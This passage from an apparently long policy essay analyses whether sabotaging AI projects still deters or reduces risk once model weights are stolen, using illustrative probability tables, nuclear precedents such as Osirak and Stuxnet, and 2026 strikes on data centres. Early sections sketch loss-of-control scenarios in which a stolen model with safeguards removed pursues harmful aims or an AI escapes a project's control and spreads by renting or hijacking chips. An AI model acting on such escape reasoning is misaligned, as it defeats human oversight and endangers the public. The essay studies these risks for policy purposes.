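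There seems to be no published estimate of how much compute a loss of control would take, and the amount depends on which AI system is the dangerous one. If the stolen model would itself pursue harmful aims once someone removed its safeguards, 16 chips are enough for it to start doing so. It would need more chips for each further group of copies, so its growth would depend on whether it could rent or hijack them.

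If only a much more capable successor would be dangerous, a stolen copy is a threat only when its holder can build that successor. This is closer to the danger that Hendrycks and Khoja, and Barnett and Scher, mean when they write about recursion and superintelligence. A state that fears such a successor has much the same targets as one that fears domination, and has little reason to worry about a small group with a stolen file.

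The risk from a holder with a few thousand chips is harder to assess. Such a holder might train a stolen model to act more independently, with fewer precautions than the original developer took, and could do so in a building that wouldn't stand out in satellite images. Whether this could produce an AI system that people couldn't control depends on how close the stolen model already was to being one. No evidence settles that question for unreleased models.

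### How a stolen copy ages

A stolen model's weights stay the same while other models improve. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the developer's newest model six months after the theft will have been trained with about 2.2 times as much compute as the stolen one, and with better methods. Open-weight models also catch up with the stolen model, currently within a year of its release.

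A thief that wants to overtake a rival gains a temporary advantage from a stolen copy. The copy's age matters much less for misuse. A model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so five years later, even if newer models are more capable. A stolen model's value for hacking falls faster, but only if defenders use better models to find and fix the weaknesses it could exploit.

The compute limit weakens over time because AI work is becoming much cheaper. Stewart, citing research by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, reports that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, over the past three years. If that continued, an attack that costs $1,000 today would cost about $80 in a year and $6 in two. The rate varies a lot with the level of performance, and Epoch AI's estimates of the yearly fall in the cost of running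 models range from 9-fold to 900-fold.

The holder of a stolen copy benefits from only part of the fall in the cost of running AI models. Cheaper chips and better software for running models help the holder. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. But much of the fall in cost comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing, and the holder has to switch models to benefit from them. The stolen copy then loses its value, because the ability it gave the holder has become easier to get elsewhere.

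Researchers also keep finding ways to train models of the same ability with less compute. Training the most capable models still takes enormous clusters, because the leading developers use these gains to build even more capable ones. A state that fears domination by a rival can therefore expect the rival's most threatening project to stay large. But if a danger begins at some fixed level of ability, reaching that level takes fewer chips every year.

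Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing power of Horinger. If AI research could ever run by itself on a site the size of Colossus 2, and its cost fell 13-fold a year, a site the size of Horinger could do the same work about a year later. After two years it would take the equivalent of about 7,000 H100s. That rate might not hold for research, which is harder to measure than the tasks in benchmarks. If it did hold, the smaller project would come too late to dominate anyone, because the leaders would have moved on, but an AI system that escaped the project's control could be just as dangerous. A saboteur would also have far more places to search by then.

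## What sabotage achieves when other copies remain

Sabotage may make a state much safer even when other copies of a stolen model remain, if it disables the holders that pose most of the risk. People who call sabotage futile are right that ending the danger entirely means finding and disabling every holder, and that the odds of doing so fall quickly as holders multiply.

### The odds of disabling every holder

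Suppose a saboteur has a 90 per cent chance of finding any given holder of a copy, and a 90 per cent chance of disabling a holder it has found. The chance of doing both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. If the outcomes for different holders are independent, the chance of disabling all n holders is 0.81ⁿ.

| Number of holders | Chance of disabling all of them | Average number left working |
|---|---|---|
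| 1 | 81% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 66% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 35% | 1 |
| 10 | 12% | 1.9 |

These success rates are invented, and they are higher than a real saboteur could expect. Even so, the saboteur would probably fail to find or disable at least one holder if there were four or more. To have even odds of stopping all of ten holders, it would need a success rate of nearly 97 per cent at finding each one and the same at disabling it. A saboteur who doesn't know whether the model has two holders or six has somewhere between a 28 and 66 per cent chance of stopping them all, and can't tell afterwards whether any are left.

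A 90 per cent chance of discovery might be a reasonable assumption for a government that runs the model in a large data centre, but it is far too high for a group with two servers in a back room. If the chance of finding such a group were 20 per cent, and the chance of disabling it once found were 90 per cent, the chance of disabling all ten of ten such groups would be about one in 28 million. After a public leak, nobody could count how many people held a copy.

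The outcomes might also be linked. An informant in the network that shared the copies could expose every holder at once. If the saboteur had a 90 per cent chance of finding all ten holders together, and still had to disable each one separately, its chance of complete success would rise from 12 to 31 per cent. But the first strike would warn the remaining holders to move their copies, so the saboteur would have to hit them all at about the same time.

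### Why complete success is the wrong test

Against ten holders, this saboteur disables eight on average but misses at least one 88 per cent of the time. Whether the sabotage is worthwhile depends on how much risk the remaining two pose.

If each of the ten holders independently has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9 per cent, so the total risk is 65.1 per cent. Disabling one holder lowers the total risk only to 61.3 per cent, a small reduction for an act that might start a war.

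A campaign against all ten holders does much better. With an 81 per cent chance of disabling each one, it reduces the average risk per holder from 10 per cent to 1.9 per cent and the total risk to 17.5 per cent. A state could reasonably want that result even though the campaign would very probably leave at least one holder with a copy.

Holders are unlikely to be equally dangerous, since only those with a lot of compute can build a successor to the model. So suppose instead that one holder has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other nine have 1 per cent each. The total risk is 1 − 0.7 × 0.99⁹, or 36.1 per cent. Disabling the most dangerous holder cuts it to 8.6 per cent. That reduction is about seven times the one in the earlier example, although nine working copies survive in both. Disabling one of the small holders would cut the risk only to 35.4 per cent.

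These percentages are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. They also apply to a disaster so large that only the first one matters, but many kinds of misuse, such as criminals breaking into hospital computers, can happen repeatedly. If ten holders each had a 10 per cent chance of causing such an attack, they would cause one on average, and disabling one holder would prevent a tenth of the expected harm. Police forces work on this basis and do not expect to catch every criminal.

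### When the holders' risks are linked

Copies of the same stolen model may share the same flaw. Suppose there are ten holders, and a 10 per cent chance that the model would turn against people in all ten holders' hands once its safeguards were removed, and otherwise in none. The total risk is then 10 per cent, the same as the risk from any one holder, so disabling nine of the ten would not reduce it.

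| Holders | Link between their risks | Total risk | Total after disabling the most dangerous holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 10% | None | 65.1% | 61.3% |
| Ten at 10% | Complete | 10% | 10% |
| One at 30%, nine at 1% | None | 36.1% | 8.6% |
| One at 30%, nine at 1% | Complete | 30% | 1% |

The effect is similar but weaker when the holders' risks are only partly linked. If a model had a 20 per cent chance of being flawed, and each holder of a flawed model had a separate 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 20 per cent with ten holders and 15 per cent with two. Disabling eight of the ten would remove only a quarter of the risk.

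So the futility argument is sound when the risks are linked and the holders are about equally dangerous, as when the fear is that the stolen model is itself uncontrollable. It doesn't apply to the fear that a rival will use the model to build something much more powerful. Few holders could do that, and removing the most likely one removes most of the risk, whether or not the risks are linked. Terrorist groups with stolen copies are closer to the example of ten independent holders, except that the saboteur would have much more trouble finding them.

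Sabotage can also make the surviving holders more dangerous. Suppose the other nine rushed to replace the leader, with fewer precautions. If the risk from each rose from 1 to 5 per cent, the total risk would be 37 per cent, slightly more than before the attack. A victim that rebuilt its project and tried harder would also be more dangerous.

### Backups, rebuilding and delay

In these calculations, a disabled holder never recovers, but real ones often would. Developers regularly save copies of a model's unfinished weights, called checkpoints, during training. In MIRI's analysis of MAIM, Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance so closely that they would plausibly notice interference before training ended. They could then return to the last good checkpoint. A developer that took two weeks to notice would lose about two weeks of training.

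Finished weights are easy to back up because a 2,000-gigabyte file fits on a portable drive. An attack that wiped every running copy of a model would therefore do little more than interrupt a careful developer's work.

Unlike a model, chips can't be restored from a copy, so replacing them determines how long a serious attack delays a project. The victim may not have to wait for new chips if it can use someone else's. Wildeford and Delaney argue that developers can increasingly spread training over several sites, and that a determined military project might put its data centres underground. For now, though, the biggest single sites have an advantage in training the most capable models. An American developer that lost its main site could look for spare capacity at home, where most of the world's new computing power has gone. A Chinese developer that lost the Horinger site would have very few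 comparable sites to turn to, and those would presumably already be in use.

At the other extreme, if police seized the 16 chips of a small group that held a copy of the model, the group could rent 16 more by the hour and load the model from a hidden drive. The seizure would delay the group by days, and only arresting its members would be likely to stop it.

The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. Suppose a project carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, and that in five years a treaty or better defences will remove the risk. The total risk over the five years is 41 per cent. An attack that shuts the project down for one of those years cuts it to 34 per cent. But if nothing will remove the risk after five years, the attack only postpones the danger. The case for MAIM therefore depends on states using the time to reach an agreement.

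A state that fears domination by a rival can compare the delay caused by sabotage with the rival's lead. The United States is probably less than a year ahead of China, so a six-month outage could erase much or all of its lead. Stolen copies would make the sabotage more effective in that case, because the lagging country could keep working with the leader's model while the leader rebuilt.

### How much of the target an attack reaches

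Abecassis doubts that any form of sabotage could reach enough of an AI project to stop it. Malicious software designed to damage hardware would have to work on different makes of chip, owned by different organisations in different places, and operators could limit the damage simply by switching off the power. Missiles and drones would also struggle to hit enough targets, and using them would have diplomatic consequences. He concludes that sabotage would delay an AI project and make it more expensive but would not guarantee its failure.

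His main example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. He says it probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. Destroying the same share of an AI project's chips would have a small effect. A training run of the largest size likely in 2026 would take about 11 weeks on Colossus 2, and nine or ten days longer with 11 per cent fewer chips. To stretch the run to two years, the attacker would have to destroy about nine in ten chips.

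That calculation assumes that the surviving chips keep working normally. An attack on the power supply or the cooling could stop all of them until engineers repaired the damage, so the share of chips destroyed may understate the disruption. An attacker could also strike more than once.

Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined crisis. In two of them, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, teams representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. He has never seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development.

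This evidence is suggestive but weak, as he acknowledges by calling it a limited sample. Players can achieve only what the organisers or the rules allow, so a game in which sabotage slows a project partly reflects someone's prior belief that it would. The games do show that informed people tend to sabotage early and often when they can, and that they don't treat a partial result as pointless.

### The data centres hit in 2026

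Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 provide some evidence from a real war. They affected two sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The attacks forced the sites offline and disrupted banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026).

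Cloud companies protect customers against the loss of a data centre by running several in the same region, each able to take over from another. This works for a fire or a power cut. But TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that attacks knocked out two of the three groups of data centres in the Emirates at once, and the standard recovery plans failed. Customers who wanted copies of their data further away had to arrange that themselves.

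On 30 April, about two months after the first strikes, Amazon still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected repairs to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Neither the Emirati nor the Bahraini region could yet support customers' applications, and Amazon had suspended billing there. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take nearly six months.

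So a handful of drones can put large data centres out of action for months. That is long enough to matter in a close race, and much longer than it takes to restore a checkpoint. The delay would probably be different for a frontier AI project. Iran hit the Amazon sites more than once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*, and repairs are slow in a region at war. A company training its most important model would probably also spend more to speed up repairs, but it might have no second site of the same size to move to.

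The attacks had little effect on anything that people had copied elsewhere. A customer with a remote backup could start again in another country while the damaged buildings stood idle. The same would be true of a frontier developer's weights and of any copy a thief held.

### Osirak

States have attacked one another's nuclear programmes since the 1940s, and the results are the best historical evidence of how much time sabotage gains and whether the victim tries harder afterwards. The most disputed case is Osirak, a reactor that France sold to Iraq. In 1979, Israeli agents set off explosions at the French plant that was making its parts. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had begun operating, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it.

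Estimates of the delay range from none to 15 years, the figure that the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak gave in 2002. The political scientist Dan Reiter, a sceptic, points out in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs. Iraq's own scientists expected about 2 kilograms a year, and even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5. Diverting enough for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive rods some 1,200 times in front of French technicians, and France could have stopped supplying fuel.

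Saddam Hussein responded by expanding the programme. He brought back a leading physicist he had imprisoned and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute gives a smaller figure, a tenfold increase in people and money at the site. Iraq stayed in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the loss of the reactor while the weapons work went on elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their buildings.

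Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter discusses Jeremy Tamsett's argument that the attack forced Iraq to give up plutonium for uranium enrichment, which it found much harder. Kenneth Pollack, a former American official, argued that the delay was temporary but lasted just long enough for the war and the inspections that followed to end the programme. Reiter replies that Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 even without the raid, because it had not solved the problems of designing a weapon.

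Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) used newer Iraqi sources and concluded that both sides were partly right. The attack set off a new, secret weapons programme, but it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Her account is the most convincing of these because it explains both the bigger effort and the lack of a weapon in 1991. It also means that the raid looks like a success largely because another war stopped the programme before Iraq had a bomb. A state that sabotages an AI project can't count on a later event to stop the project in the same way.

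### Stuxnet

The United States and Israel developed Stuxnet to slow Iran's uranium enrichment without bombing the country. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, recounts that the worm changed the speed of centrifuges at the Natanz plant until some broke, while showing operators old readings so that everything seemed normal. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than ordinary breakdowns would explain.

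In a later analysis quoted by Dawn, the same three experts judged that the attack had delayed the plant's expansion in 2010 and used up some of Iran's limited supply of spare centrifuges. But they judged that it had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium, which Iran would have to enrich further for a bomb. According to the Cato Institute, that stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. The institute also quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that Stuxnet slowed enrichment only temporarily.

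Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argued that the Stuxnet attack may on balance have helped Iran. She considered the evidence of damage circumstantial and the 2009 version of the worm neither very effective nor well timed. No one can know how fast Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium would have grown without the attack, so the dispute over how long it delayed Iran is hard to settle, though a delay of months is easier to defend than one of years.

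Iran continued to add centrifuges, though it may have planned to all along. Aanonsen notes that it also seems to have given its own cyber operations higher priority, and carried out a destructive attack in 2012.

Researchers disagree about whether a better cyberattack could do much more. Aanonsen describes Lennart Maschmeyer's argument that improving an attack's speed, intensity or control tends to weaken the other two. Jason Healey replies that cyberattacks can hit many systems at once, that repeated attacks add up, and that states have so far held back from trying for worse effects. Maschmeyer's argument is a good fit for Stuxnet, which took years to plan and broke about a ninth of the machines within its reach. Healey's argument may fit a state that believes its survival is at stake.

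### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and began attacking the country again in February 2026. The damage appears to have lasted longer than Stuxnet's. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, told the Security Council in October 2026 that there was no evidence of Iran repairing the damaged sites. By then, the sites hit in June 2025 had apparently gone unrepaired for sixteen months.

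That isn't the same as a sixteen-month delay to a bomb, which outsiders can't reliably measure. In June 2026 the IAEA still could not inspect the sites affected by the 2025 war, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). Grossi called the lack of information a "serious proliferation concern" in The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*. If Iran were rebuilding in secret, as Iraq did after Osirak, inspectors who couldn't visit the country would be unlikely to know. There is no public evidence that Iran has redoubled its effort, but there is also very little evidence that it hasn't.

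The most serious gap in the strikes is that much of the uranium Iran had already enriched may have survived, even though the attackers badly damaged the plants that produced it. The IAEA is worried about a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites experts who warn that Iran may still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing.

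This resembles an attack on an AI project after someone has stolen its weights. The owner can make more of the dangerous product only slowly or not at all, but a portable quantity remains where the attacker may not be able to reach it.

### What the wider record adds

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It finds that peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime strikes did less, because the attackers often missed their targets or didn't know where the important ones were. The sample is small, several of the attacks hit the same sites, and nobody can observe how a programme would have gone without the attacks.

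The strikes that worked came long before the target was close to a weapon. Kreps and Fuhrmann call this a paradox, because early strikes are also the hardest to justify under international law. It is also a problem for MAIM, under which a state is expected to wait until the threat is imminent. By then the rival would have experienced staff, many chips and plenty of backups, and a thief might already have a copy of its best model.

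Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, attributes part of the pattern to the number of targets. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one main facility, so Israel had to destroy only one building in each country. Iran had at least half a dozen important sites even before the recent wars. In 1991, some Iraqi facilities survived an American bombing campaign partly because the Americans didn't know they existed. Someone who secretly holds a stolen model has the same advantage, and the copy is much easier to hide than a uranium plant.

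The effect of sabotage also depends on what the target already knows. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) suggests that a country with little nuclear technology may decide after an attack that rebuilding is too expensive. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster, and its leaders have invested too much to give up. A frontier AI developer is in the second position. A poorer country that had just obtained a stolen model and had only a small data centre to run it in might be easier to discourage.

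*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* also examines why states attack, using every case Fuhrmann and Kreps could identify between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that the attacker's view of the threat mattered most, and found no support for the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds states back. So a frightened government may sabotage an AI project even if its advisers expect only a modest delay, though its rival may not believe beforehand that it would.

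### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nobody can copy fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. If Iran had enough uranium for ten bombs and gave half to an ally, it would have enough left for five. A holder of model weights can give them to a hundred others and still have them. Destroying a uranium plant therefore limits how many bombs can follow, but destroying an AI laboratory does not limit the number of copies.

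Fissile material is also hard to move and needs more work before it is useful, whereas stolen weights are ready to run. The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* estimates that recovering and disposing of Iran's 60 per cent uranium would take weeks, if not months, and require special machinery and protective suits.

The comparison with nuclear programs works better for equipment, because advanced chips, like centrifuges, are scarce and slow to replace. The history of nuclear strikes is therefore a fair guide to attacks on a project trying to build the next model, but a poor guide to attacks meant to eliminate a model that already exists.

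Even for the next model, sabotage could have larger or smaller effects than the nuclear cases suggest. A six-month delay would hardly matter to a weapons programme that takes a decade, but it could decide who leads in AI. The victim also has less room to expand in response, because the leading AI companies already spend tens of billions of dollars, whereas Iraq could enlarge a programme of 400 scientists many times over. An attack might still persuade a government to take over a private project, protect it with its armed forces and move it underground.

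The nuclear record contains almost no evidence about sabotage after a weapon exists, because nearly every target was a country that did not yet have a bomb. Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but did not go ahead. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed by a long way. Once a dangerous model has leaked, a saboteur would be attempting something that states have considered but hardly ever tried.

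## Whether the threat of sabotage still deters

Threatening sabotage could be useful even if sabotage is a poor way to remove a danger, because a state whose threat works never has to carry it out. The outcome depends on two decisions. The government making the threat must decide whether it would really attack, and the government running the AI project must decide whether to stop or risk an attack. Stolen copies affect both decisions, sometimes in opposite directions.

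### When an attack is worth its cost

A state should carry out sabotage only if the risk it removes outweighs the escalation it may provoke. If a catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm, and an attack carries a one-in-ten chance of a war just as bad, the expected harm from escalation is about 10 units. Each percentage point by which the attack lowers the risk of catastrophe prevents one unit of expected harm, so the attack must lower that risk by more than about 10 percentage points.

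In the earlier example of ten equally dangerous holders, disabling one removed 3.9 points of risk, too little to justify the attack. Disabling the one dangerous holder among nine minor ones removed 27.4 points, enough to justify the attack even if it had only a 40 per cent chance of working.

Attacking one of several equally dangerous holders becomes less worthwhile as their number grows. Suppose each has a separate 20 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe. Disabling one holder prevents the catastrophe only if that holder would have caused it and none of the others would have, so with n holders it reduces the risk by 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹. That is 20 percentage points with one holder, 16 with two, 10.2 with four and 8.2 with five. If an attack is worthwhile for a reduction of 10.2 points but not for 8.2, the saboteur should attack when there are up to four holders and hold back when there are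 five or more. A saboteur who can't tell whether there are two holders or six therefore can't tell whether to attack.

The risk of escalation depends on whom the saboteur attacks. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If Chinese leaders thought that sabotaging an American project carried a 30 per cent chance of nuclear war, they would have to score escalation at 30 points, and sabotage would not be worth it even if it removed 27.4 points of risk. Police who raid a gang in their own country run hardly any such risk. Disabling one of the nine minor holders removed about 0.6 points, which is too little to justify a missile strike but could easily justify a police raid.

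Frightened leaders may not weigh the consequences calmly, and the history of attacks on nuclear sites suggests they might strike even when they stand to lose more than they gain.

### When the threatened state would stop

The state running the project gains G if it finishes and loses C if saboteurs disable the project, which they do with probability p. On average, continuing is worth (1−p)G − pC to the state. If stopping is worth S, the state stops when S is greater than that average, which is when p is greater than (G − S)/(G + C).

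The state running the project estimates p, the chance of successful sabotage, by multiplying the chance that its rival attacks by the chance that the attack works. Suppose the state would gain 100 (G) by finishing the project, lose 20 (C) if the project were sabotaged, and neither gain nor lose by stopping. It will then stop only if it thinks p is above 83 per cent. If attacks work 80 per cent of the time, even a threat it fully believes will not make it stop.

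Theft affects every term. The gain from finishing shrinks because a thief with a copy can follow close behind the developer. The loss from sabotage grows because the thief can keep working with the stolen model while the developer rebuilds. The value of stopping may also fall, if the thief would carry on and overtake the state that stopped. Sabotage is about as likely to work as before, since the buildings and chips are the same, but a rival may be less likely to attempt it. The table illustrates these effects with invented numbers.

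| Situation | G | C | S | Chance of successful sabotage above which the developer stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has stolen the model | 100 | 20 | 0 | 83% |
| A rival has a copy but would stop too | 50 | 40 | 0 | 56% |
| A rival has a copy and would carry on | 50 | 40 | −20 | 78% |
| Stopping is as bad as losing the project | 50 | 40 | −40 | 100% |

So theft can make the leader easier to deter, which the futility argument leaves out. In the second row, where attacks work 80 per cent of the time, the leader would stop if it thought an attack by the rival was about 70 per cent likely. Most of that advantage disappears in the third row, where the leader expects the thief to carry on.

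These figures assume that successful sabotage ends the project. Abecassis expects it only to cause a delay, and argues that a delay is too small a loss to deter a state that believes world dominance is within reach. In the first row, a project that could still recover half its gain after sabotage would end up 30 points better off than if it had stopped, so it would carry on however likely an attack was. His argument is strongest when the leader is far ahead. If a thief is close behind, a six-month delay could deprive the leader of everything it hoped to gain.

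### Stealing instead of sabotaging

A state that fears domination might prefer to steal the leader's model instead of sabotaging the project. Wildeford and Delaney cite theft as one reason to doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination, since China could use stolen models to stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that a large gap may never open if the lagging country can keep stealing models well into an intelligence recursion, in which case it would have no need to attack.

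The MAIM paper's escalation ladder lists the theft of weights as a separate step. Theft fits poorly there, because the ladder is meant to give a rival the chance to back down. Unlike a cyberattack that halts a training run, a theft that the rival never notices gives no warning. Theft can narrow the lead that frightened the thief without giving the leader any reason to slow down.

Stealing a model is also far less likely than an attack to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja write that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing the rivals' best models.

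Delaney breaks the forecast behind MAIM into three steps and gives each a probability. He puts a 70 per cent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will attack enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that America will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these give a probability of about 25 per cent. He lists China's confidence that it can catch up, partly through theft, as a reason to doubt the second step. If easy theft halved the probability of that step to 30 per cent, the overall figure would fall to about 13 per cent.

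Stealing a model is less reassuring than this suggests, because a thief with too few chips may not keep up even with the same model, as Delaney notes. A model stolen at the start of a recursion might also be hopelessly out of date a few months later, and the thief would then have to steal again or go back to threatening to sabotage the project.

Still, a stolen copy can reassure a rival in a way that promises can't. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The main difficulties they see are that the gains from breaking the promise could dwarf any penalty, and that a government's intentions can change, especially once it has overwhelming power. A rival with its own copy depends less on American intentions. Patell and Guest also note that countries expecting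 an American advantage to be temporary need reassurance only until the balance shifts. If theft were routine, those countries might expect any advantage to be brief.

Stealing the model does not help a state whose main fear is misuse. One more government then has a copy, and more people could leak it. Terrorists who already have the model remain just as dangerous.

A state that fears loss of control gains little more from stealing the model. It could test the model for dangerous behaviour, which might help it decide how worried to be, but the original project would continue. If the state developed the stolen model further, two projects could lose control instead of one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that racing takes time and money away from safety research. A state that stole the model to catch up would face the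 same pressure.

### What copies do to the conditions for deterrence

Abecassis draws on the general theory of deterrence to list seven conditions that a threat has to meet:

1. The rival can't do what the deterrer fears without crossing a red line, meaning a limit the deterrer has set.
2. The deterrer can tell when the rival crosses it.
3. The deterrer can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The rival believes that the deterrer is able to carry out the threat.
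5. The rival believes that the deterrer is willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival would gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

He thought MAIM fell short on several of these even if no weights were stolen. The spread of copies affects all but the third, because a state can announce a red line to the whole world without knowing who has the model.

MAIM's defenders suggest an intelligence recursion as the red line. Abecassis objects that this comes very late, because little separates acceptable uses of AI, such as writing software, from a decisive weapon. A country that stole a model able to automate research could reach a recursion without the huge training run that might have warned its rivals. For misuse, there may be no later step at which to draw a line, since a gang with a suitable model and 16 chips already has what it needs.

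Monitoring also gets harder as more parties hold the model. Abecassis says even developers struggle to predict what a model will be able to do, because better tools and further training keep adding abilities after the main training run. Foreign governments have to judge this from a distance. Theft helps them a little, because a state with its own copy can test the model instead of relying on spies, though it can't learn from the copy what the developer is building next.

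A would-be saboteur can still credibly threaten to disable a large data centre, but few rivals would believe that it could destroy every copy of a leaked model. It also becomes less willing to attack as more actors hold equally dangerous models, because each attack removes less risk while the downsides of attacking stay the same.

Abecassis assumes only that the rival takes costs into account, not that it is perfectly rational, and most governments would do so. He suggests that leaders who dislike risk might even give up a project when the odds slightly favoured continuing, because they would be so likely to lose an enormous investment. If so, the thresholds in the table are too high. But some holders will ignore costs altogether, and such caution would not restrain a group that had spent nothing on the model and expected to die in its own attack.

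Abecassis recommends setting the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Someone with a stolen model would still have to cross that line to build a frontier successor from it, but not to run it.

### Whether stopping costs as much as losing

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that even a believable threat of sabotage might not persuade a state to stop its AI project, because the state loses the project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it. This objection applies with or without theft.

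The formula shows how strong this objection is. If stopping is as bad for the state as having its project disabled, then S equals −C, and the chance of successful sabotage would have to exceed 100 per cent before the state preferred to stop, whatever the values of G and C (last row of the table). The state therefore does better to carry on if there is any chance that sabotage will fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a state from pursuing superintelligence. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which leaves less for research. If it refused to talk and kept fortifying its data centres, other states would have good evidence of hostile intent. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose tying the threat to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so that a rival has a reason to choose safer ones.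 They doubt that any state facing that threat would press on at all costs.

The proposal to target only risky methods is the best answer to Rehman and colleagues. A state could give up the recursion and keep its models, customers and ordinary research, so it would lose much less by stopping than by being disabled. If the gain from success (G) is 100, the loss from sabotage (C) is 20 and a project without a recursion is worth 40, the state should stop once the chance of successful sabotage passes 50 per cent. The claim about the burden of protection is weaker, because a state might accept that burden and still reach superintelligence first.

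Rivals would still have to tell a forbidden recursion from permitted research, and Abecassis thinks one will shade gradually into the other. A state could therefore edge towards the line without giving its rivals a clear reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague lines can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no one seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. They add that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. This is only modest evidence that vague lines deter, since a country might leave the grid alone for many other reasons.

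Stolen copies don't seriously weaken this reply. A state that gave up a recursion would worry that others with a copy might start one. But the few with enough chips are likely to be governments with large data centres, which saboteurs could threaten too. If copies also reached thousands of small groups, the leader would have little more reason to fear losing the race.

Mazarr has since warned that MAIM could tempt a country to hurry, because if it reached superintelligence before anyone attacked, it might be able to prevent the attack altogether. He also expects each side to watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that both protect and disperse their data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*,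 likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

Resilience measures deliberately weaken the threat of sabotage by lowering the chance that an attack succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. The disagreement is about whether a recursion that nobody can stop is more dangerous than a war over a suspected one.

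### What makes a preventive attack likely

Whether a threat is believable also depends on how often states would act on it. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND report by Burdette and Demelash, examines when the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) might lead to a preventive attack, meaning one intended to stop a rival from becoming stronger. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. After considering three scenarios, the report concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

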